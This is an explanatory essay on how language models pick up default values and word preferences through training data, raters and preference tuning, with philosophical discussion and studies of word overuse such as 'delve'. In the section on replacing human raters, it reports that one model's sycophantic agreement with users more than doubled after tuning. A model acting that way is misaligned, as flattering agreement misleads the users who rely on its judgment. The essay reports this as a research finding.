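# Whose Values and Language Preferences Language Models Encode and Reinforce

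## How a language model acquires its defaults

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to answer requests. Few requests specify everything about the answer, so the model supplies the rest, such as the tone, the vocabulary, what to mention first and what to treat as obvious. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains the rules it writes for its models in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" behaviour where neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference.

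*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares two replies to a person who types only "I'm struggling with a loss". One expresses hope that the support of the person's faith will bring strength, and the other is a reminder that healing takes time. Both are kind, and neither contains a factual error, but a devout reader may find the secular reply lacking, and a reader without religion may find the religious one presumptuous. The secular reply looks neutral mainly to people who would have chosen it anyway, and a reply that first asks about the mourner's beliefs puts a question to someone who came for comfort. No reply suits everyone equally well. In a five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 models did.

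Which reply appears depends on how the model's makers trained it. Training goes in steps, and different people make the choices at each.

### Predicting text

Developers begin by collecting a very large amount of text and adjusting the program's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Given the sentence about a loss, it may continue with the rest of a forum post or a page of a novel instead of replying as an assistant would. Whether it leans towards religious or secular consolation depends roughly on how often each follows similar words in the collected text.

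The people who most influence a model's defaults are those who wrote its training text, and few of them knew they were contributing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces where that text comes from. Most developers use some version of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots that grew from a list of addresses the public supplied in 2008. The archive favours wikis, news sites and blogs over other parts of the web, and it leans heavily towards English. An active minority writes most of the web itself, and people from rich, educated, Western countries are over-represented in that minority.

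Developers then discard most of the raw text, as much as 90 per cent according to Ziems and colleagues. Much of it is spam or duplication, and models train better without it. But a filter needs a standard of quality, and CCNet, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, took its standard from Wikipedia. Its developers trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, measured how well that model predicted the text of each web page, and dropped the pages it predicted poorly. This method readily keeps neutral, semi-formal prose in the third person but often removes text in minority dialects. Other developers write a definition of good text and have an existing language model apply it, so whoever wrote the definition decides what is kept. The amount of text can also differ extremely between languages. One multilingual collection holds 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English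 and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

### Imitating example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. It learns to respond like an assistant at this stage. If the people who write the examples console grieving people in secular terms, the model will usually do the same.

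The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's researchers described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, many modern systems learn from millions of examples, a mix of human writing and synthetic text (text written by another model). Stanford researchers, for instance, trained their Alpaca model on examples they had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A default can pass this way from one model to another without the second model's developers choosing it.

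### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to judge which of two condolences is better than to write a good one, and preference learning makes use of this. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a rater (a person paid to judge them) ranks them, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rater's choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded a batch of pairs, each with a preferred answer and a less preferred one.

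The link between scores and choices is a simple formula. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,A) − r(x,B)))).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73 per cent chance. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so a rater who picked the religious condolence because she shares the faith and another who picked it because the sentence was more graceful produce the same record.

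The raters for InstructGPT were a small team of contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time and that, to save money, usually only one of them judged each comparison. The "human preference" recorded for a divisive prompt may therefore be one person's. Volunteer pools can also be unrepresentative. OpenAssistant, a public project, drew more than 13,000 contributors, but Ziems and colleagues note that 89 per cent of its annotators identified as male.

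Raters also follow instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. They told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. Customers also influenced the model because they supplied most of the prompts, and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees and their networks.

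Developers seldom state explicitly how much say raters should have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold real authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions bind the company. The appropriate checks depend on the role. Checking raters' answers against ones prepared by staff makes sense if the raters stand in for the staff. High agreement among raters is a good sign if they are judging a matter of fact, but hardly a sensible target if they represent a divided public. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, so in this framework they were at least partly an extension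 of the staff.

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters could choose only among the responses they were shown. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model rarely produces the religious condolence, few comparisons will include it, and raters will rarely have the chance to choose it.

Many developers have since replaced much of this human labour. The preference data for Olmo 3, an open model whose training is unusually well documented, came largely from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 pairs, a large model's answer was assumed to be better than a tiny model's, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers for another 125,000. After this stage, the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled, an unintended default. *Rufus-Air* (2026),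 another published recipe, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model and adds no new human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that feedback from a model may carry over that model's biases. It adds that companies rarely run the whole sequence only once and keep revising the preference data, reward models and policies.

As companies rely less on hired raters, written guidelines matter more. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* presents a long document describing the values the company wants its model Claude to have. Claude itself uses the document to write example answers and rank possible responses, both of which can be used to train later versions. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith call the document "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. At OpenAI, dozens of employees have written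 parts of the corresponding document, the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves changes. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the matters it covers have no single morally correct answer that everyone could accept, but someone on the staff still has to choose a default. Both companies also acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so a written guideline is good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of what its model does.

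### What tuning does to the probabilities

The last step is to train the assistant towards answers with high rewards. Left unchecked, this would push the model into whatever odd text happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the model that strikes the ideal balance:

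p_tuned(y|x) = p_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt and y a possible answer. p_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and p_tuned(y|x) is its probability after tuning. r(x,y) is the reward. β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. Z is the sum of p_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this result. The starting model is also usually not the raw base model: for InstructGPT it was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so that p_base already included what the contractors' examples had taught. (OpenAI's researchers used the letter β for the strength of the penalty, which makes their β run in the opposite direction.)

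As an invented example of the formula, suppose the starting model gives the religious condolence 10 per cent of the time and the secular one 90 per cent. Suppose also that raters prefer the religious one 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, the religious share rises to 23 per cent, and with β = 3 it rises to 69 per cent. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and only β, which engineers choose, differs. When β is above 1, tuning shifts the odds by more than the raters' own split. This is one way that tuning can amplify a slight preference in the data into a large one in the output.

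If the starting model gives the religious condolence only once in a thousand times, the same raters and the same β of 3 raise its share to about 2 per cent. The starting model's habits persist because the reward multiplies its probabilities instead of replacing them. An answer with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however much people would have liked it.

The base model also affects defaults through the reward model, which developers usually build from a language model. Christian and colleagues studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models,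 the gap narrowed as they added comparisons, but it took around 100,000 to reduce it substantially. One-word answers differ greatly from a conversation with a mourner, and the models in those training runs were small, but the result makes it hard to treat r(x,y) as a record of only what raters wanted.

### Resemblance, treatment and influence

People who call a model biased may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

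People who say a language model encodes certain values may mean that its answers resemble the views of some groups more than those of others. For example, a model that consoles people in secular terms by default is closer, on that point, to secular people. A model encodes a value or a way of writing when it has acquired such a tendency in training. Researchers can look for this tendency by comparing the model's answers with people's answers.

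They may mean that the model treats some groups better than others. Ziems and colleagues distinguish several such harms. The model may work less well for some users, stereotype or demean a group, or skew who gets jobs, loans and other opportunities. None of these harms follows from the model resembling one group more than another. A model with a secular default might plan a requiem mass as competently as a civil funeral. Another might closely match a group's opinions in a survey and still mark down job applications written in that group's dialect. Testing for unequal treatment requires varying the user, or the person under discussion, and holding the rest of the task fixed.

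Saying that a model reinforces a value or a wording may also mean that people's use of the model makes it more common or more accepted than it would otherwise be. Whether this happens depends on how many people rely on the model and how much of its output they keep, which can't be established by studying the model alone. The effect can also reach people who have never used a chatbot. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a doctor who takes clinical notes with a model's help, and whose patients are affected by the result. Similarly, if a widow's friends draft condolence letters with an assistant and most of the letters tell her that healing takes time, her sense of what one writes to the bereaved may change, regardless of her own beliefs.

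## How values differ from language preferences

A language preference is a liking for certain words, phrasings, registers (levels of formality) or dialects over others that say the same thing. A value is a view about what is good, right or important that its holder takes to be supported by reasons. For example, one friend may write to a widow that healing takes time, and another that things will get easier eventually. Their letters offer the same thought and differ by a language preference. A third friend who writes that she owes it to her children to be strong is expressing a value, and she may disagree with him.

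Training does not separate values from language preferences, because developers record raters' choices but not the reasons for them. Researchers' definitions can also combine the two. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, count a model as misaligned with a group when its output fails to match the group's "opinions, values, and/or expectations", which covers both a moral view and a fondness for the word "delve". They add that whether overusing "delve" is a failure depends on whose word preferences a model should reflect.

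### Three marks of the difference

A writer choosing between "delve into" and "explore" faces a different kind of choice from a legislator deciding whether a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who asks for it (voluntary euthanasia).

One way to tell a value from a language preference is by the reasons that bear on the choice. An editor who changes "delve into" to "explore" may explain that "explore" is shorter, that "delve" sounds pompous, or that readers now associate "delve" with chatbots. These reasons concern an English word and its readers, not the article's subject, so they wouldn't apply to a translation of the article. The reasons for or against euthanasia concern the patient's suffering, whether the request is voluntary, whether frail people would feel pressured to ask, and whether killing is ever permissible. These reasons would be the same in Dutch or Japanese.

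Many word choices rest on custom more than taste. The philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another would have worked as well if everyone had followed that instead. Driving on the left and spelling "colour" with a "u" are both examples. A British editor has a good reason to correct "color", but if she worked in Boston, the same reason would favour keeping it.

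Values and language preferences also differ in whether people who don't share them contradict each other. A writer who uses "delve" and one who uses "explore" need not disagree about anything, since each can accept the other's sentence as true. If they argue about whether "delve" is an ugly word, they do disagree, in roughly the way people disagree about food. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* gives an example in which Bob finds aubergines tasty, Margaret denies that they are, and neither seems to be making an error. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines such a case as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. According to Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, this possibility is one of the main everyday reasons for thinking that taste and comedy lack objectivity.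 People who argue about euthanasia also contradict each other, but few of them would accept that neither side has made a mistake.

The last mark is whether a person thinks others are mistaken for choosing differently. Someone who prefers "explore" can watch a colleague write "delve" without thinking the colleague is wrong. Someone who believes that euthanasia is wrong normally thinks people who permit it are mistaken, and may want the law to stop them. Because this mark concerns a person's attitude, it doesn't always coincide with contradiction. Many people think their neighbours are mistaken for saying "ain't", although they and their neighbours don't disagree about any claim about the world.

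### How a realist, a relativist and an expressivist draw the line

Kölbel sets out a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless. Suppose Ana believes that euthanasia is permissible and Ben believes that it isn't. If it is permissible, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The problem is that the argument applies equally to disagreements about taste, such as whether aubergines are tasty.

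Moral realists believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, so they accept the argument about euthanasia and hold that one side is wrong even if nobody can find out which. A realist would naturally draw the line between values and language preferences by whether such facts exist, which puts Ana and Ben's disagreement on the values side and the choice between "delve" and "explore" on the other. Some realists would also insist that when two people disagree about beauty or taste, one of them must be wrong. Kölbel objects that this ignores a difference people plainly make: two people who disagree about how many others are in a room will count again, but if they disagree about sardines they leave it there. One milder option for realists is to say that both people reasoned flawlessly, although one of them ended up with a false belief. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement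 and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste is compatible with realism.

Baghramian and Carter (2025) summarise relativism as roughly the view that truth and falsity, or right and wrong, depend on differing conventions and frameworks, and have authority only within them. On a simple version, "euthanasia is permissible" just means "my standards permit euthanasia". Ana and Ben then no longer contradict each other about euthanasia, and their difference starts to look like a difference in preference over the word "delve". Kölbel objects to this translation with an example about changing one's mind. Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, looks at more paintings, and by Wednesday believes he isn't. She will now say that her Monday belief was false, but it is still true that she preferred Matisse on Monday, so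 the belief and the preference can't have been the same thing. The objection is at least as strong for morals, because a person who changes her mind about euthanasia says that she used to be wrong, which she wouldn't say if she had only tired of "delve".

In Kölbel's own relativism, Ana and Ben still contradict each other. They disagree about a single claim, but it is true from some perspectives and false from others, and a person is at fault only for believing what is untrue from her own. Kölbel doesn't treat every subject as a matter of opinion, because people learn, along with their language, which subjects call for agreement. If one person correctly believes that a room contains 25 chairs, nobody else can correctly deny it, but a teacher will let a child call chocolate ice cream delicious without sharing the opinion. A relativist has to decide whether euthanasia is more like the chairs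 or the ice cream, and Kölbel lists moral value among the subjects where faultless disagreement may be possible. Even if euthanasia is more like the ice cream, the reasons for and against it would have little in common with the reasons for and against a synonym.

An expressivist holds that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval and disapproval instead of describing facts, so truth can't distinguish "euthanasia is wrong" from "'delve' is ugly". A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, concluded that people cannot really dispute questions of value, and that when they seem to, they are disputing some related fact, such as how often patients are pressured. Simon Blackburn's later version lets moral judgments conflict logically. Kölbel replies that his own argument can then be restated without the word "true", because Blackburn would surely accept that if euthanasia is not permissible, it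 is a mistake to judge it permissible. An expressivist can still distinguish values from language preferences by whether holding the attitude involves wanting others to share it. To condemn euthanasia is partly to want others to condemn it, but a person can dislike "delve" without wanting others to dislike it.

All three can therefore keep the distinction, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between them to study whether a model has a default on euthanasia. They would disagree about whether such a default can be wrong or can only differ from what some people think.

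### Words that carry a value without stating it

The distinction between values and language preferences is easy to apply to "delve" but harder to apply to words that people choose partly because of their values. Such words are common in the subjects where a model's defaults matter most.

When a patient ends her life with a drug that a doctor prescribed for the purpose, supporters of the practice often call it "assisted dying" and opponents often call it "assisted suicide". The choice resembles a language preference because both names refer to the same act, but people defend their choice with reasons about the act, such as whether hastening a death that is already near resembles other suicides, and they think the other name is misleading. The name can also easily go unchallenged in an argument, because someone who replies that assisted dying shouldn't be legal disputes the law but not the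 name. An assistant that summarises the debate has to call the act something, and using either name by default will favour one side a little, however balanced the rest of the summary is.

Forms of address can also involve both convention and value. French has two words for "you", the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous", and a model that translates an English email into French must pick one. Between friends the choice is a matter of custom, but if an employee says "vous" to a manager who replies with "tu", the difference shows their ranks. Which word shows deference is a convention in Lewis's sense, while who deserves deference is a question of value. Seventeenth-century Quakers knew the convention but said "thou" to magistrates as well as to servants because they thought it wrong to honour rank.

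The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin terms, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", with thick ones, such as "kind", "selfish" and "cruel", which both evaluate and describe. Calling an act "selfish" tells the reader more than calling it "bad", because it also reports that the person put herself ahead of others to some considerable degree. An assistant that changes "a cruel teacher" to "a strict teacher" therefore removes an accusation as well as changing the style.

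Philosophers disagree about how a word like "rude" comes to carry an evaluation. Philippa Foot argued that the evaluation can follow from description alone. If a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, then it is rude, and anyone who accepts the first part but denies the second has misunderstood the word. Since "rude" condemns, the description alone seems to yield a condemnation. Critics reply that the same argument would take someone from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd" and then to "this is bad in a way", yet a person can accept the description and refuse to condemn the display without contradicting herself. She rejects the sexual morality that people normally use "lewd" to convey. An atheist may feel the same about "blasphemous", and a believer in unrestrained capitalism about "selfish". A model that uses some of these words and avoids others encodes some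 of those moralities by default.

Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* uses "convey" as a general term for the ways a word can pass on an evaluation. The evaluation may be part of the word's content, as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". The speaker may presuppose it, treating it as already agreed. Or the hearer may infer it from the speaker's choice of this word over a neutral one, which philosophers call an implicature. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes one way to tell these apart, the cancellability test. "There is the door" can be an invitation to leave, but a speaker can add "and I'm not asking you to go" without contradiction, so the invitation was only an implicature. "She was cruel to him, and I don't mean that there was anything bad about it" sounds much odder. Context complicates the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia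 of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that many writers think a thick term can be negative in one setting and positive in another.

Counting a model's words won't always reveal its values, and removing evaluative words won't always make it neutral. A report that states only that a guard beat a prisoner for an hour leaves readers to conclude that this was cruel, and some will find the omission evasive.

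### When a language preference becomes a value

People also hold values about language itself. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and that people who speak it are more competent. This belief has two of the three marks. People who hold it give reasons for it, such as clarity, logic or education, and they think people who speak differently are mistaken. It lacks the remaining mark because "They were playing" and "They was playing" mean the same thing.

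"They was playing" breaks a rule of standard English, but it is regular in many English dialects, whose speakers are following a different convention. The belief about competence is a factual claim, and a person's dialect is poor evidence of her ability at anything other than speaking standard English. It is still reasonable to teach the standard, which is useful because so many people know it. A teacher can tell a pupil to avoid "ain't" in a job application without believing that people who say it are stupid.

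*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (Milano, Plum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Luxembourg, where Luxembourgish, French and German are all official languages. French-speaking staff use the phrase "En français, s'il vous plaît" ("In French, please") when a customer addresses them in Luxembourgish. The literal meaning is a practical request, but many Luxembourgish speakers treat it as a sign of unwillingness to integrate. The researchers took 150 reader comments on language from the national broadcaster's website and labelled each sentence by whether it expressed one of five themes, such as national identity, what newcomers must do to belong, or who is responsible for the state of the language. They found at least one of these themes in 430 of the 703 sentences. The two experts who labelled the sentences agreed on 78 per cent of them before discussing the rest, so even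 specialists don't always see the same value in a remark about language.

A model can favour the standard variety of a language even if none of its developers believes that standard speakers are superior. The Wikipedia-based filter removes text in minority dialects whether or not anyone holds that belief, and a rater may prefer standard prose only because it seems more polished. Milano and colleagues cite research in which text from language models reproduced standard language ideology in the United States. A separate test is needed to show whether models also judge speakers by their dialect.

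### Whether models keep kinds of good apart

English uses "good" for a kind act, a correct sentence and a valuable watch, and people rarely confuse the three. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models do. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to planning an attack on a crowd. For one set, they wrote four versions of each sentence, from flawless to badly ungrammatical. For another, they added an object to the background and varied its price. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which is a cheap Casio in one version and an Omega worth thousands of dollars in another. Each set had 68 sentences, and the morality of the deed was unrelated to the grammar in the first set and to the price in the second.

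Native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to +10, with one group judging morality and another grammar. They kept the two separate, and the correlation between the ratings across all 68 sentences was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" scored about 9 on both. The ungrammatical version, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes", scored −7.0 for grammar but 8.7 for morality. A sentence about selling fake cancer medication scored 8.2 for grammar and −8.1 for morality.

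Many models mixed up the different kinds of good. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an ungrammatical one about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water. The correlations below come from Cho and colleagues' results. A model that kept the kinds of good apart would have high correlations in the first and third columns of figures and correlations near zero in the other two.

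| Model | Its grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Its grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Its price ratings and retail prices | Its price ratings and moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
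| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Wicked deeds lowered the models' grammar and price ratings, but bad grammar and cheap watches hardly affected their moral ratings. This confusion was mostly absent from the strongest commercial models. The price result is harder to interpret than the grammar result because the study compared the models with retail prices and collected no human ratings of economic value, and people might also be swayed a little by the deed beside the watch.

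"Grammatical" in this study means grammatical in standard English. One of the researchers' examples of bad grammar is "They was playing soccer last night", which a linguist would call dialectal. The study therefore shows that some models confuse moral goodness with conformity to standard English, and it doesn't separate real errors from regular features of a dialect.

Cho and colleagues also looked inside several open models. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over 48 sentences about good deeds and over 48 about bad deeds, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that runs from bad to good. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way, using pairs such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg for price.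 They could then measure how far along each direction a test sentence lay.

In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75, although the sentences were built so that morality and grammaticality were unrelated. As with the ratings, a sentence's morality affected its grammatical position far more than its grammaticality affected its moral position. In the same model, positions on the price direction correlated positively with morality in an early layer (0.37) but negatively in a middle one (−0.80). Price and morality are therefore entangled, but a higher price doesn't consistently go with greater morality.

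Base models, which haven't been trained on raters' preferences, already showed the overlap between morality and grammar. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of "good" in ordinary text are partly responsible and that later training may strengthen the effect. They couldn't inspect the commercial chat models, but they found the same overlap in embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They suggest that the chat models may also have this overlap internally and correct for it later. That is possible, but embedding models are different products, and the ratings from the strongest chat models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, show almost no sign of the overlap.

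To find out whether the moral direction was causing the bad ratings, the researchers altered it while the model was working. If x is the list of numbers at some layer and d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1, the altered list is

x′ = x − α(d·x)d.

This erases the sentence's position on the moral direction when α = 1 and reverses it when α = 2, so that good becomes bad. Erasing the position had no reliable effect, and the researchers don't know why. Reversing it moved Qwen's grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change, but the model's agreement with people on moral judgments dropped from 0.92 to 0.68. Cho and colleagues call suppressing morality "not an ideal solution", since it may harm a model's behaviour in many other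 ways.

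## Why models favour certain words

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, write roughly 10,000 abstracts (short summaries) of biomedical papers. The model used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 times per million in abstracts by human scientists. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want this language preference and many readers dislike it, so it is a useful case for studying how a model can acquire a default that nobody chose.

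### How researchers find overused words

The basic measure is how many times a word appears per million words of text. Comparing a model's rate with the rate in human writing shows whether the model overuses the word, and comparing the base model with its tuned version helps to show when in training the overuse began.

Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that were much more common in 2024 than in 2020. They set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept only those that GPT-3.5 also used more than people did. This last check matters because a word can spread for other reasons. "Mash", for example, became ten times as common, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. The remaining 21 words included "delve", "intricate", "realm" and "underscore". Most of them are far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific preprints than in GPT-3.5's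 abstracts, so the model probably wasn't just reproducing the frequencies in its training text. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't published that text.

Models also overuse certain words in languages other than English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the original ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 16 human endings and 5,180 of the model's. Verbs meaning "emphasise", "stress" or "highlight" were among the model's 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

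Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta releases in both forms, calling the tuned one Instruct. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, cut each in half, and had both versions continue from the first half. Each version produced more than two million words. The table shows some of the largest increases.

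| Word | Base model, per million words | Tuned model, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million is roughly one appearance in the base model's text, so the exact size of the largest increases means little. The increase for "radar" is probably an accident, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the subject. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human scientists did in the real second halves.

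An earlier test on Llama 2 also suggested that tuning contributes to the overuse of certain words. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable texts were to the base and tuned versions, with higher scores meaning less predictable. GPT-3.5's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones for the base model (1.633 against 1.616) but clearly more predictable for the tuned model (0.886 against 1.051). The two versions share an architecture, so it is unlikely to explain the difference, but something other than the overused words may have made GPT-3.5's abstracts easier to predict.

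Neither test shows which part of tuning is responsible. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to preference learning, partly because they knew of no evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes overuse. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) has since found that one Mandarin sentence pattern became more common during both supervised fine-tuning and preference learning. A base model can also be a poor guide to how a model would write without chatbot influence. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models, including Llama's, may have learned from other models' output. If so, comparing them with tuned models would tend to understate how much tuning contributes.

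### Whether raters prefer these words

If preference learning is the cause, raters should favour texts that contain the words. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, participants chose the abstracts with the words slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance. They did dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had heard it was a sign of a chatbot. The researchers had also told ChatGPT which words to include, which is likely to make an abstract worse when a word doesn't fit the content, such as "surpasses" in an abstract that compares nothing.

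The 2025 experiment avoided this problem. Juzek and Ward reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each, without telling it which words to use. They discarded versions that were too long or too short, and any that contained one of the 21 best-known words, including "delve". They scored each word by its percentage increase in use from the base model to the tuned model, divided by 1,000, and scored each remaining text by adding up its words' scores. One use of "reliance" adds 3.2 to a text's score, and one use of "nuanced" adds 8.3. They then chose 30 pairs of texts with nearly equal lengths and large differences in score. The higher-scoring texts averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

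The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person was to judge 20 pairs, and the researchers kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Participants preferred the word-heavy version to the plainer one 52.4 per cent of the time.

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8 per cent. They say this rate is in line with earlier online studies. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks, in which a sentence in the middle of the text told them to click the left button. Excluding people who weren't reading is reasonable, but real raters may not read every word either, so the remaining participants may be more careful than the raters who train models.

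It is also not certain that the preference exists. In the main statistical test, the odds of so large a difference arising by chance are less than one in a hundred, but the test treats every rating as independent, even though the same people judged many pairs and the same 30 pairs were used repeatedly. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 49 to 55 per cent and includes an even split. The very high significance they report for this model comes from comparing 52.4 per cent with zero instead of with 50. The experiment is still better evidence than the one in India.

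Participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. This fits the theory poorly, because "nuanced" had increased more than any other word in the tuned model. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" may have done in India. Readers could have grown suspicious of it after Llama's raters had finished, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after the experiment and would need new data to confirm it. They also studied only one model family in one language, and other features of the word-heavy texts may have influenced people's choices.

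### How a slight preference could become a strong habit

A preference of 52.4 per cent seems far too weak to make a word 20 or 50 times as common. Tuning can enlarge it, however, as in the example of the two condolences. If two answers differ in reward by Δr, the formula for the tuned model implies:

new odds = old odds × exp(β·Δr)

Here β is again the weight given to the reward. A reward model that matched a 52.4 per cent preference exactly would give the word-heavy text an advantage of

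Δr = ln(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.096.

The odds of the word-heavy text increase by a factor of about 2.6 with β = 10 and about 18 with β = 30. If the starting model wrote such a text 1 per cent of the time, the trained model would do so about 2.6 per cent of the time with β = 10 and 15 per cent with β = 30. The effect is much larger when raters have a stronger preference. If they split 60 to 40 and the starting model produced both kinds of text equally often, β = 10 would turn the even split into about 98 to 2.

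These figures are an illustration. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on their ratings, and they measured a preference between whole abstracts, not single words. The calculation shows only that a preference too slight for raters to notice in themselves could still lead a model to favour a word noticeably.

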